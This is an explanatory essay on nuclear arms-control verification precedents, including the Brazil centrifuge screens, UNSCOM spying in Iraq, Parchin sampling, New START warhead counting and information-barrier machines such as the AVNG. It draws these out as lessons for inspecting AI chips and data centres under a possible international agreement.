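In early 2004, as Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, IAEA inspectors found some of the equipment hidden behind walls and coverings. According to NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions*, Brazil admitted hiding it and said it was protecting its own technology.

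The IAEA wanted a better view of the centrifuge halls to make sure that nobody could divert uranium to a weapons programme. Weighing cylinders at the door would not have been enough, because screens that hid the centrifuges could also hide an undeclared pipe. If gas could enter or leave through that pipe, the weights of the declared cylinders might balance while the plant produced something else.

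Some outsiders doubted Brazil's explanation. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argues that Brazil was more likely hiding where the centrifuges came from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco. Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling blueprints to Iraq, and the Wisconsin Project cites evidence that he and other experts had helped Brazil too. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* mentions persistent rumours of a Urenco or Pakistani design, while Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. The evidence about the centrifuges' origin is suggestive at best. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) also pointed out that the IAEA was inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities at the time. Brazil therefore could not easily claim that such inspections were incompatible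 with commercial secrecy.

Brazil and the IAEA settled the matter by giving inspectors partial access to the centrifuges. On 19 October 2004, Brazil reportedly let inspectors see the centrifuges' pipes and valves but not their other components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). The inspectors returned in November to verify the plant's design, and the two sides reached an agreement soon afterwards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Inspection innovation* reports that inspectors now make routine and unannounced visits to Brazil's centrifuge plants and take gas samples from the process lines.

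Whether Brazil was protecting an invention or concealing a purchase mattered little to this settlement. The origin of the centrifuges would have interested anyone investigating the illicit trade in nuclear technology, but inspectors could check for diversion at Resende without knowing it. For that, they needed to see everywhere the gas could go. The dispute also suggests that it is best to negotiate over screens before anyone builds them. Durst and colleagues advise designers to discuss access with the IAEA from the earliest stage, and to lay pipes so that an inspector can follow them by eye.

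### Article 7 of the Additional Protocol

Brazil and the IAEA had to improvise partly because Brazil had not accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA drew it up after the discovery that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme alongside its declared one. Under the protocol, inspectors can ask to see any place on a declared nuclear site, normally at two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection and at 24 hours' notice if they are not.

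Article 7 of the protocol provides for managed access. If a state asks, the IAEA must agree to arrangements that protect commercial secrets, prevent the spread of information useful for making nuclear weapons, or meet safety and security requirements. But these arrangements must not stop the IAEA from doing what it needs to give "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Durst and colleagues advise operators to identify the places where they want to restrict access, and explain why, when they submit their declaration.

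Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, Article 7 has no list of permitted measures such as shrouds and switched-off screens. The parties can therefore design measures to suit each site, but they also have more to argue about. The article also does not define "credible assurance". Durst and colleagues say that if a host hides too much for the inspectors to reach a conclusion, the matter may go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, and the inspectors will typically return once the two sides have clarified the terms. This process might suit a host that only wants to delay the inspection.

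National rules can restrict inspectors further. American regulations forbid giving the IAEA any information "of direct national security significance" during complementary access visits (eCFR, *Scope and conduct of complementary access*). The United States already has nuclear weapons, so it matters little whether inspectors can rule out a secret programme there. In an AI agreement between great powers, the same exception would cover many of the sites that the other side most wanted to check.

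The useful principle in Article 7 is therefore that the host may choose how to protect a secret so long as the inspector can still answer the agreed question. The article does not specify who decides when the question has been answered.

### Espionage in Iraq

Inspectors in Iraq had much wider rights, at least on paper. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical weapons agent. But it borrowed most of its experts from governments and relied on those governments, especially the United States, for intelligence and surveillance equipment.

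UNSCOM needed this help because Iraq was hiding things. By the mid-1990s the inspectors believed that Iraqi security units were moving documents and equipment out of buildings shortly before inspections, and UNSCOM teams began to carry radio scanners to listen in on these units. The same organisations also protected Saddam Hussein, so recordings that helped an inspector find a hidden missile part could also help someone plan a coup or an air strike.

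In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used the eavesdropping for its own purposes. In March the *Post*, citing American government employees and classified documents, alleged that US intelligence had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. It had used them for about three years to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM, according to the report.

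Speaking anonymously to the *New York Times* in January, some American officials conceded that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. In public, the State Department said the United States had helped UNSCOM overcome Iraq's concealment, but denied working with UNSCOM to gather information for undermining the Iraqi government. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied that it had spied for anyone. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who had run many of UNSCOM's most confrontational inspections and resigned in August 1998, said the United States had taken control of the eavesdropping and passed on only part of the results.

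These accounts establish that American intelligence had people inside the teams, but they do not settle the purpose of the operation. Ritter had fallen out with his government, and the newspapers relied heavily on unnamed sources. The officials' admission is stronger evidence because it embarrassed the government they worked for.

The revelations did not drive UNSCOM out of Iraq. Iraq had stopped cooperating in October 1998, and the inspectors left in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Some of the bombs hit the security organisations that UNSCOM had been studying, which made Iraq's complaints harder to dismiss, although the United States had other ways to find these targets.

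The scandal made it very difficult for UNSCOM to return. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, whose inspectors were UN employees. Hans Blix, who led the new body, accepted tips from governments but refused to trade inspection findings for them. His inspectors entered Iraq only in November 2002, after a gap of almost four years.

For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and many governments had treated the accusations as an excuse for obstruction. They were partly that, but they were also partly true. An inspectorate that borrows staff and equipment from one of the host's enemies cannot promise to keep its findings confidential. The hidden antennas are an especially awkward precedent for data centres, since many proposals would have inspectors install monitoring devices next to the chips.

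### The samples from Parchin

At Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, Iran did some of the inspectors' work itself. The IAEA had information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber there in about 2000 for explosive tests related to nuclear weapons. Iran denied this and said the complex was an ordinary military site.

Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005. On the first visit, Iran let them choose one of four areas and enter any building in it. They found nothing suspicious, but neither visit included the building where the IAEA later believed the chamber had stood. When the agency asked to see that building in early 2012, Iran refused. Satellite images over the following months showed demolition, earth-moving and new asphalt.

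Iran agreed with the IAEA in July 2015, alongside its nuclear deal with six world powers, on a plan to settle the old questions about weapons research. The terms for Parchin were confidential. The following month the Associated Press reported, from a draft it had seen, that Iranians would take the samples with their own equipment. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, said he knew of no similar arrangement. Opponents of the deal in the US Congress compared it to letting an athlete take his own drug test at home.

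Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, replied that it was wrong to suggest the agency had handed over its inspections to Iran, and that the arrangements were consistent with its normal practice. He visited the building in September and confirmed the next day that Iranians had wiped the surfaces for samples, but said the IAEA had monitored the process and established that the samples were authentic. An Iranian spokesman said no inspectors had been present when the samples were taken. Both statements could be true if the inspectors watched by camera. Because the final terms remained confidential, outsiders had to rely on the agency's own account of how well it had supervised the sampling.

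A host that had rigged the sampling would probably have produced results more favourable to itself. In December 2015 the IAEA reported two particles of uranium that appeared to have been processed by people, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. It also said that the samples did not support Iran's account that the building had stored chemicals for explosives, and complained that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify anything.

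The delay of more than three years probably did more damage than letting the host's technicians take the samples, which was the critics' main concern. Little is lost when a host's technician takes a sample if the inspector chooses the spot, supplies the materials, watches without interruption and seals the bag. But no such procedure can recover evidence that the host has already dug up. Keeping the terms secret did separate harm, because even a sound procedure could not reassure governments that were unable to examine it.

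### The protocol that Washington refused

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but set up no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. By the spring of 2001 they had a nearly complete draft, under which states would declare certain biodefence laboratories, vaccine plants and other facilities. Inspectors would visit some of these at random and could investigate suspected violations. The host would largely decide how much inspectors saw on the random visits.

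In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, even with amendments. He argued that it would not catch violators and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The talks collapsed soon afterwards.

Inspections could expose real business secrets. A drug company may spend years developing a microbe that produces a valuable protein, and an inspector's swab might pick up living cells. A thief could then copy the microbe without understanding it, as with stolen model weights.

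In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant capable of producing microbes, and had planned to make a more potent form of anthrax. The government described this work as defensive research, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows. Officials told the newspaper that wanting to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the convention's proposed verification protocol.

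Mahley's doubts about effectiveness were also partly justified, because ordinary laboratories use the same equipment as a weapons programme and a few hours of cleaning can remove much of the evidence. But addressing this objection with stronger inspections would have put more secrets at risk, which was his other objection. Supporters of the protocol replied that even weak inspections would make cheating riskier, and that secret work on germ bombs was the kind of activity about which other countries would want reassurance.

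The protocol failed before any inspector had leaked a secret. Its protections for the host weakened the inspections enough that the US government doubted their value, but still did not satisfy the agencies and companies with secrets to protect. A government in that position has little reason to sign, so the drafters of an AI agreement would at least need to show that their inspections could catch a serious violation.

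## Counting warheads on missiles without seeing them

The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear missiles for most of the period between 1988 and 2020, although few objects are more secret than a nuclear warhead. A long-range missile carries its warheads in its nose, on a platform under a shroud. Each warhead sits in a reentry vehicle, a cone that protects it from heat as it falls through the atmosphere. The cone's shape affects its accuracy and how it appears on radar, so a good look at one could help the other side's missile defences. Each government therefore covered its cones before letting the other's inspectors stand within five metres and count them.

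The inspections took place under three treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles. START, in force from 1994 to 2009, limited long-range missiles and bombers. New START followed in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

### What was in the tube

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors mainly had to tell one missile from another. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads and could reach Western Europe, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one warhead. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and both travelled on large trucks in closed tubes called canisters. The Soviet Union had also moved SS-25s to some former SS-20 bases, where an inspector might see only a row of canisters.

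Opening every canister would have exposed the permitted missiles too. American inspectors could instead place a neutron detector beside the canister, near the missile's nose. The plutonium in a warhead constantly emits neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall. Three warheads together produce a different pattern of readings from one. The inspectors compared their readings with reference measurements of real missiles. The readings showed how the neutrons were distributed around the nose, which reveals much less about a warhead's design than a detailed gamma-ray measurement would.

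The test identified the warheads, not the missile. The Soviet Union could in principle have loaded an SS-20 with a single warhead to make it resemble an SS-25, but it would then have given up two of the missile's three warheads.

The neutron test was no use at the Votkinsk factory in the Urals, because missiles left it without their warheads. The factory had made SS-20s and now made SS-25s, and American inspectors lived beside it and watched the gate. They had an X-ray machine large enough for a missile in its canister. A full image would have shown how the Soviets built their rocket motors, so the inspectors could scan only a limited section around the second stage, where the two missiles differed. They could also have up to eight canisters a year opened. In March 1990, during a dispute over how the machine would operate, the Soviets sent out several missiles without a scan. The two sides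 later settled the dispute.

### From the silo to the viewing room

START inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the maximum attributed to its type. New START was the first treaty to include verification of actual warhead numbers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. If the host declared four warheads on a missile that could carry ten, New START inspectors checked that it carried four.

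Inspectors first had to know which missile the declaration referred to. The host gave every missile a unique identifier, which it could not change, and notified the other side when the missile moved. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* describes the next steps in detail.

The inspectors landed at an agreed airport and then named the base they wanted to see. Within an hour, the host had to keep missiles on the base, along with any closed vehicle or covered object big enough to hide one. Its crews could not start mounting or removing warheads. When the inspectors reached the base, the host told them how many warheads each deployed missile there carried, and they then chose one to check. A host that had overloaded several missiles would therefore have had to lie about all of them before knowing which one the inspectors would pick.

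If the missile was in a silo, the inspectors confirmed the silo's location with a satellite navigation receiver. The receiver belonged to the host, but the inspectors had tested it at two known points, one chosen by each side, and sealed it in its case. The reading had to be within 12 seconds of arc of the declared position, which is about 370 metres in the north-south direction.

The inspectors then watched from no more than 50 metres away as the silo door opened. They kept the silo's rim in sight while the host's crew detached the missile's front section (its nose) and lifted it into a vehicle that the inspectors had already looked inside. Each inspector had up to three minutes to look down the silo and check that the whole front section was gone. The team could then follow the vehicle to a building set aside for the viewing, keeping it in sight all the way.

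The inspectors searched the building for other warheads and left the room. While they watched or sealed the exits, the crew took off the shroud and put covers over the reentry vehicles. This was the step the host most wanted to keep private. The inspectors did not need to see it, because they knew no warhead had been in the room beforehand and none could leave unnoticed.

Finally, the inspectors came back in and counted the covered cones. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to view them from no more than five metres away. The host chose where the inspectors stood, but the place had to give a clear view. Before the crew replaced the shroud, the inspectors could search the room again, including the space under the shroud, in case someone had taken a warhead off the platform and hidden it.

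The inspectors used simple equipment, which left less room for hidden surveillance devices like the antennas in Iraq. A team brought measuring tapes, compasses, torches, pocket calculators and 100 tamper-proof seals. The host supplied the camera, and its escort took the photographs, which the inspectors could request only when they had an unresolved question about an object or building. The host could also impound any device that it thought had another use.

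### Proving that an object is not a warhead

A missile's front section may also carry other objects, which an inspector could mistake for warheads when they are covered. If the host said such an object was not nuclear, it had to demonstrate this to the inspectors' satisfaction. It could choose to use a neutron detector for this.

The host's staff first measured the natural neutron background at least 50 metres from the front section. They took two readings and averaged them. If the average was B counts, the object passed so long as its own average, also from two readings, was no higher than

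B + 4√B,

rounded up to a whole number. With a background of 100 counts, for example, the limit was 140.

The square root allows for chance, because neutrons arrive at random and repeated counts of the same background typically differ by about the square root of the count. With the limit set at four times that amount above the average, a harmless object should fail less than once in a few thousand tests. If an object did fail, the inspectors wrote the result in their report, and the two governments could raise the matter in a joint commission.

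The inspectors chose the point on the object to measure and told the escort where to put the detector, between seven centimetres and two metres away. Highly enriched uranium emits far fewer neutrons than plutonium, so a nuclear object containing only uranium might still have passed the test.

Both sides also had to trust the detector. Each had to let the other examine an example of every model before its first use and partly dismantle the detector sets intended for inspections. The sets then stayed at the airport in sealed containers. On arrival, the inspectors could check the seals, select a set and test it before taking it to the base.

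The host could use the detector only on objects it had declared non-nuclear, and the inspectors had no right to measure the covered warheads. New START counted every reentry vehicle on a deployed missile as a warhead, whatever was inside it, so a host gained nothing by mounting an empty one. The inspectors could therefore confirm the number without the much harder task of measuring what the warheads contained.

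### When the cover hid too much

Inspectors could rely on the count only if the covers could not hide extra warheads. Under START, each side complained that the other's covers might do so, and the two governments did not settle their main disputes until more than ten years after the treaty took effect.

One dispute concerned the American Trident II, a submarine missile that START counted as carrying eight warheads. In February 2005 the United States demonstrated its cover to Russian inspectors at the Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia. The U.S. government's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005) describes the solution, in which two pairs of inspectors would watch American staff measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor. In the demonstration this gap was 23 or 24 centimetres, depending on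 the version of the missile, and later measurements had to fall within three centimetres of that figure. Such a small gap presumably showed that the cover was in the right place and had no room for another warhead above the motor.

The Russian SS-25 missile caused a similar dispute under START, which attributed only one warhead to it. The cover used during inspections was 229 centimetres long and up to 134 centimetres wide, and the Americans wanted to be sure that it hid no more than one warhead. Russia demonstrated the cover in February 2006. The U.S. government's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) describes how later inspectors would check that they were seeing the same cover, fitted in the same way.

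The inspectors measured four dimensions of the cover's rear frame twice, and the averages had to be within five per cent of those recorded at the demonstration. The escorts threaded a wire through the frame so that nobody could take it apart, and the inspectors sealed the ends. A longer cord ran from the frame to the outside of the cover. The inspectors sealed this too and watched its ends during the viewing to confirm that the frame they had measured was still inside. Afterwards they checked all the seals.

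In both cases the inspectors would add an asterisk to their report, with a note that the cover had "indirectly confirmed" the number. Because they would not have seen each warhead's outline, they would be relying on the earlier demonstration and on evidence that the host had used the cover in the same way again. This inference is reasonable, but weaker than a count of eight separate cones.

American accounts differ on how serious these problems were. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the State Department had complained in its 2005 compliance report that it could not determine whether Russia exceeded START's warhead limits. A week later, the newspaper listed blocked inspections of mobile missiles' warheads among Russia's past violations. However, the Arms Control Association's *State Dept. Report Supports New START; Post's Initial Story Misleading* (2010) points out that the State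 Department's next report found Russia in compliance with START throughout the treaty's 15-year term. The association was campaigning for New START at the time, but the finding is the government's own. In the same government report, as quoted by the newspaper, the State Department attributed a number of the remaining issues to different interpretations of the treaty's complex inspection rules.

New START regulated covers more carefully. It defined hard, soft and combined covers, and allowed inspectors to view them before the crew installed them. A host using a hard or combined cover for the first time had to demonstrate it and let inspectors measure it. Most importantly, covers could not hamper inspectors in confirming that the number of warheads equalled the number declared. A single large cover might have been enough to show that a missile carried no more than eight warheads, but for inspectors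 to confirm that it carried exactly four, the host had to let them make out each one.

### Eighteen visits a year, then none

New START gave each side 18 inspections a year. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides them into ten "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight "Type Two" inspections, at places with only non-deployed weapons. The two countries carried out 328 inspections in all, or almost their full quotas for nine years.

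Even ten inspections a year can give a good chance of detecting cheating spread across many missiles. Suppose a host with 400 missiles secretly added one warhead to each of 50, a gain equal to about 3 per cent of the treaty's limit. If each of the ten Type One inspections checked one randomly chosen missile, they would have about a 74 per cent chance of finding at least one violation within a year. The real chance would be somewhat lower, because some of these visits went to bomber bases. A host that overloaded only one missile would probably escape detection, but would gain almost nothing.

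Both governments agreed to suspend the inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022 and Russia refused, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. On 28 February 2023, Russia gave formal notice that it was suspending key parts of the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that President Putin demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine, and that arms control talks include France and Britain, before Russia would resume. He later said that Russia would still observe the treaty's numerical limits. Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States stopped in response.

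This noticeably reduced what the United States knew about Russia's forces. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) said that the government could not certify Russia's compliance or give details of Russia's total forces. The government thought that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit during much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this estimate came from "national technical means", such as satellites and intercepted signals, rather than inspections. Analysts can count silos in satellite images, but not the cones under a missile's shroud.

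New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Russia had offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said the idea sounded good, but apparently never formally replied. After the expiry, Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. Christopher Yeaw, the American official responsible for arms control, said in mid-February that he knew of no informal agreement to keep to them, as the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia* (2026) reports. At that point, nothing had replaced the treaty or its inspections.

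A pandemic and a war ended the inspections, and neither government blamed a leaked warhead design. Protecting secrets well may be necessary for such inspections, but it cannot keep them going when relations between the governments collapse.

### Few, large and numbered

Each side had at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers, each with its own number, which made them practical to count. A reentry vehicle is too big to carry out by hand, and removing one from a missile takes a crew and equipment, so stopping movement at the base for a day was enough to preserve the evidence. AI chips are far smaller, and a single large cluster can contain many times more of them than the number of warheads either country was allowed.

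The inspectors also started with an exact declaration, so they only had to check whether the number declared for one missile was true, rather than search Russia for warheads or estimate how many there were. A single clear mismatch would have been hard for the host to explain.

Both governments had accepted that the count would reveal some information of military value. The count showed how a country spread its warheads among its missiles, and therefore how many more some missiles could carry. The Federation of American Scientists says that American submarine missiles carry four or five warheads on average and could carry eight. The inspectors did not learn the warheads' design or explosive power.

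Inspectors also did not learn how many warheads the host kept in storage, because New START did not limit those. An inspector who counted four warheads on a missile built for eight knew only how many it carried that day. The federation estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 stored warheads to its submarines, though this would take many months because each submarine would have to return to port.

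## Information barriers for measuring nuclear warheads

New START inspectors could count covered cones without checking what was inside them. Counting would not be enough under a treaty that limited stored warheads or gave a country credit for dismantling them, because a host could seal scrap metal in a container, declare it a warhead and destroy it in front of the inspectors while keeping the real one. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) argues that inspectors would need to check that each weapon is genuine before its destruction counts. Since the late 1980s, researchers have been building machines for this check that measure an object's radiation but show the inspector only whether it passes.

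### What the radiation gives away

Warheads contain plutonium, highly enriched uranium or both, and these metals are radioactive. Each isotope (a variety of an element with a particular atomic weight) emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. A detector can count the rays at each energy. The resulting graph, called a spectrum, has peaks that are hard to imitate with any other material, so it is good evidence of what is in a closed container.

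But the spectrum also contains information the inspector does not need. The heights of the peaks show the proportions of the isotopes. Metal and explosives absorb low-energy rays more than high-energy ones, so comparing the peaks gives clues about the material around the plutonium and its thickness. Neutrons help to reveal the mass, because plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, and these bursts become more frequent as the amount of plutonium grows.

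Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, warn that someone could use measurements of a warhead to reverse-engineer it. The Soviet Union accepted some of this risk in 1989, when it let independent American scientists measure the gamma spectrum of one of its warheads on the Black Sea. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) notes that members of the group later published theoretical models of a simplified warhead. A nuclear power could not properly offer such a measurement to inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help that country build them.

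### From the detector to the light

Under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA sought a way to place plutonium taken from weapons under IAEA monitoring while it was still in secret shapes. Their experts chose to measure attributes, which are agreed properties that an item must show to count as what the host declares it to be. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) lists three. The item had to contain plutonium, have a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, which is typical of weapons-grade material, and hold more than an agreed mass of plutonium. The experts left that mass open, expecting it to depend on the stock that the inspectors were checking.

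The initiative led to a machine called the AVNG. According to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019), all three parties worked on the initial design, the United States paid for the machine, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, built it.

To use the AVNG, an operator places a sealed container inside a ring of neutron detectors, near a germanium detector for gamma rays, and closes the door. The electronics record the energy of each gamma ray and how many neutrons arrive at nearly the same time. The machine then holds the full gamma-ray spectrum, which may be secret.

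A computer then works out the isotopic ratio from the gamma-ray peaks and combines it with the neutron count to find the mass of plutonium. Suppose the neutron count corresponds to 227 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show that plutonium-240 makes up 6.5 per cent of all the plutonium. The total is 227 ÷ 0.065, or about 3.5 kilograms. (The real calculation also allows for other isotopes that emit neutrons.) The computer compares the results with the thresholds and shows the inspector only a green or red light for each attribute.

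The design is meant to prevent anything else from getting out. The machine stands in a room that blocks radio signals. Langner and colleagues specified computers without hard drives that would run programs from read-only chips and store measurements only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If someone opens a door during a secret measurement, a separate watchdog circuit cuts the power.

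When the item is not secret, the operator can use an open mode, where a monitor shows the spectrum and all the calculated values. An inspector can then check the machine's arithmetic on a known sample. This check is useful only if the machine works the same way when the monitor is off. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes separate computers for measurement and control in the AVNG. Only the control computer receives the signal that an item is secret, and it cannot send anything to the measurement computer.

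### Four cans of plutonium

VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG to American observers in June 2009, with the mass threshold set at 2 kilograms. A Russian plant had made four test items for the project. *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG*, by Livke, Hauck and colleagues, gives their certified contents. From these one can work out which lights an error-free machine would show.

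| Item | Plutonium | Ratio of plutonium-240 to 239 | Plutonium present? | Ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.994 kg | 0.072 | Green | Green | Red |
| B | 3.477 kg | 0.072 | Green | Green | Green |
| C | 0.999 kg | 0.254 | Green | Red | Red |
| D | 2.006 kg | 0.107 | Green | Red | Green |

Only item B passes. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) reports that the AVNG showed the correct lights for A, B and C, and for a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The paper does not describe a measurement of item D, which would have been the hardest test because an error of 0.4 per cent in its mass could have changed a light.

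The Russians did not let the American observers into the secure area. The observers sat in a conference room with a telephone and watched each morning's work on video in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the recording. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave. They chose one item for measurement and asked for a calibration with an empty container, which the machine correctly rejected.

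These precautions would have made the video hard to fake, but they could not rule out a hidden switch inside the machine. The AVNG also did not measure a real weapon component. The machine recognised containers of non-secret material by grooves in their sides, so the staff filled in the groove on item C's container and measured it again as if it were secret.

Item B was a steel can of plutonium oxide powder, extracted from the spent fuel of power reactors, so it was not part of a weapon either. That might not matter under an agreement meant only to lock up weapons-grade plutonium. But under a treaty that counted warheads, a host could keep its warheads and hand over cans of powder instead.

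The United States had used a stricter test nine years earlier, in August 2000, when it measured one of its own nuclear weapon components behind an information barrier at Los Alamos in front of a Russian delegation. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) describes how the system checked six attributes in about an hour. The additional attributes were the plutonium's age, whether its shape was roughly symmetrical, and the absence of oxide, a check that a can of powder would have failed. However, the inspector learns more about the weapon from each extra attribute. Comparing an item with a stored measurement of a genuine warhead, called a template, is stricter still, but somebody then has to keep the template safe.

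The mass threshold involves a similar compromise. The Los Alamos system used 500 grams because the US government had already disclosed that every plutonium core in its weapons contains at least that much. A green light therefore revealed nothing new about the mass. But a host whose cores each contained 4 kilograms could submit 600-gram lumps instead and keep 3.4 kilograms from each core. A higher threshold would limit this kind of cheating, but would also reveal more about the true mass.

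### How green and red lights can leak a number

An inspector who could change the threshold could work out the mass from the red and green lights alone. Suppose a secret item contains 3.3 kilograms of plutonium and the inspector knows only that the mass is between 0 and 8 kilograms. He sets the threshold at 4 kilograms and gets a red light, then gets green at 2 and 3 kilograms and red at 3.5. After these four measurements he knows that the mass is between 3 and 3.5 kilograms. Each further measurement halves the range, so with a perfectly accurate machine, ten in total would give him the mass to within 8 grams.

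Fixing the threshold does not prevent this if he can change what is in the chamber. If the threshold is 2 kilograms and the secret item weighs 1.6 kilograms, the light is red. If he adds a known sample of 250 grams, the total is 1.85 kilograms and the light stays red. If he adds a 500-gram sample instead, the total is 2.1 kilograms and the light turns green. He can conclude that the item weighs between 1.5 and 1.75 kilograms.

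Repeating the same measurement can also leak information when the mass is close to the threshold, because small random errors sometimes change the colour of the light. If the machine's typical error is 100 grams and the light is green 84 times out of 100, the mass is probably about 2.1 kilograms. If an attribute required plutonium to be more than 20 years old, repeated visits would reveal roughly when the host had made an item, because inspectors would see when it passed that age. The Los Alamos system avoided this by checking whether the plutonium dated from before 1 January 1997.

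A host can prevent most of this leakage by writing the thresholds into the agreement, controlling what goes into the chamber and limiting how often anyone measures the same item. The inspectors can still test the machine on as many known samples as they like, as long as they never measure one together with a secret item.

### Whoever touches the machine last

Before a machine takes classified measurements, the host has to certify that it is safe and will not leak them, and the inspector has to authenticate it by checking that its lights show the true result. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, write that either task is fairly straightforward alone. Doing both is difficult because each side wants to be the last to examine the machine in private, since whoever has it last could tamper with it.

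In practice, the host has the advantage. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, assumes that the host will supply the equipment even if both sides design it together, because anything that enters a nuclear weapons site must meet the site's safety and security rules. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton physicist, told Princeton Engineering (*Vintage Apple computer system*, 2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". The inspector can't check for this by taking the machine apart after the measurement, because it will have held secret data.

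A rigged machine could also pass every test and show a false green light only after an odd sequence of button presses, or when it detected a faint gamma-ray signal from a source hidden in the container wall. The AVNG's one-way link would not block that signal, because it would arrive through the detector.

Joint design reduces this risk, because each side learns what every part is for and can object to parts it does not understand. American and Russian experts worked on the AVNG this way, with monthly calls and, in the early years, two meetings a year. Luke concludes that adversaries can design such a machine together, but that this project took much too long. He blames the delays on staff turnover, since replacements had to catch up, and on budgets and policymakers. MacArthur and colleagues, however, say that the project explored some of the problems of joint development but was not a true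 example of it.

MacArthur and colleagues propose combining joint design with a random choice between identical machines. If the host builds and certifies ten, for example, the inspectors pick one for the inspection and another to take home, where they can cut it open. The host can allow this because the machine they take home has never measured anything secret. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspectors should find the rigging at home. If it has rigged five, there is about a 28 per cent chance that the inspectors use a rigged machine and take home a clean one. If they take three machines home, the host's best chance of success falls to about 13 per cent, achieved by rigging two.

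These figures hold only if the inspectors would recognise a rigged machine when they took it apart. The host must also be unable to swap the chosen machine before the measurement, so the inspectors have to seal it or watch it constantly inside the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues admit that the method can become cumbersome and expensive.

Erasing the data after each measurement protects the host, but makes the machine harder to maintain. Langner and colleagues report that two early American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the machine gave no information about what had gone wrong, and that engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggest letting the host read error codes on a private display, through a one-way connection so that the inspector can be sure the host cannot send commands back.

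### A computer from the early 1980s

Both sides can check a machine more easily if it does less. One American system, built between 2005 and 2008, instead used as much commercial equipment as possible, including a version of Windows XP. Its designers reasoned that neither side was likely to have tampered with products made for the general market. White concludes that this made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate, because general-purpose software does many things the measurement does not require.

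Kütt and Glaser instead built their information barrier around an Apple IIe home computer. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, while a modern chip has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed and mapped its whole circuit. Kütt and Glaser argue that nobody in the 1970s would have built a hidden function into the chip to defeat a warhead inspection not yet imagined, and that such a simple processor leaves little room for hidden software.

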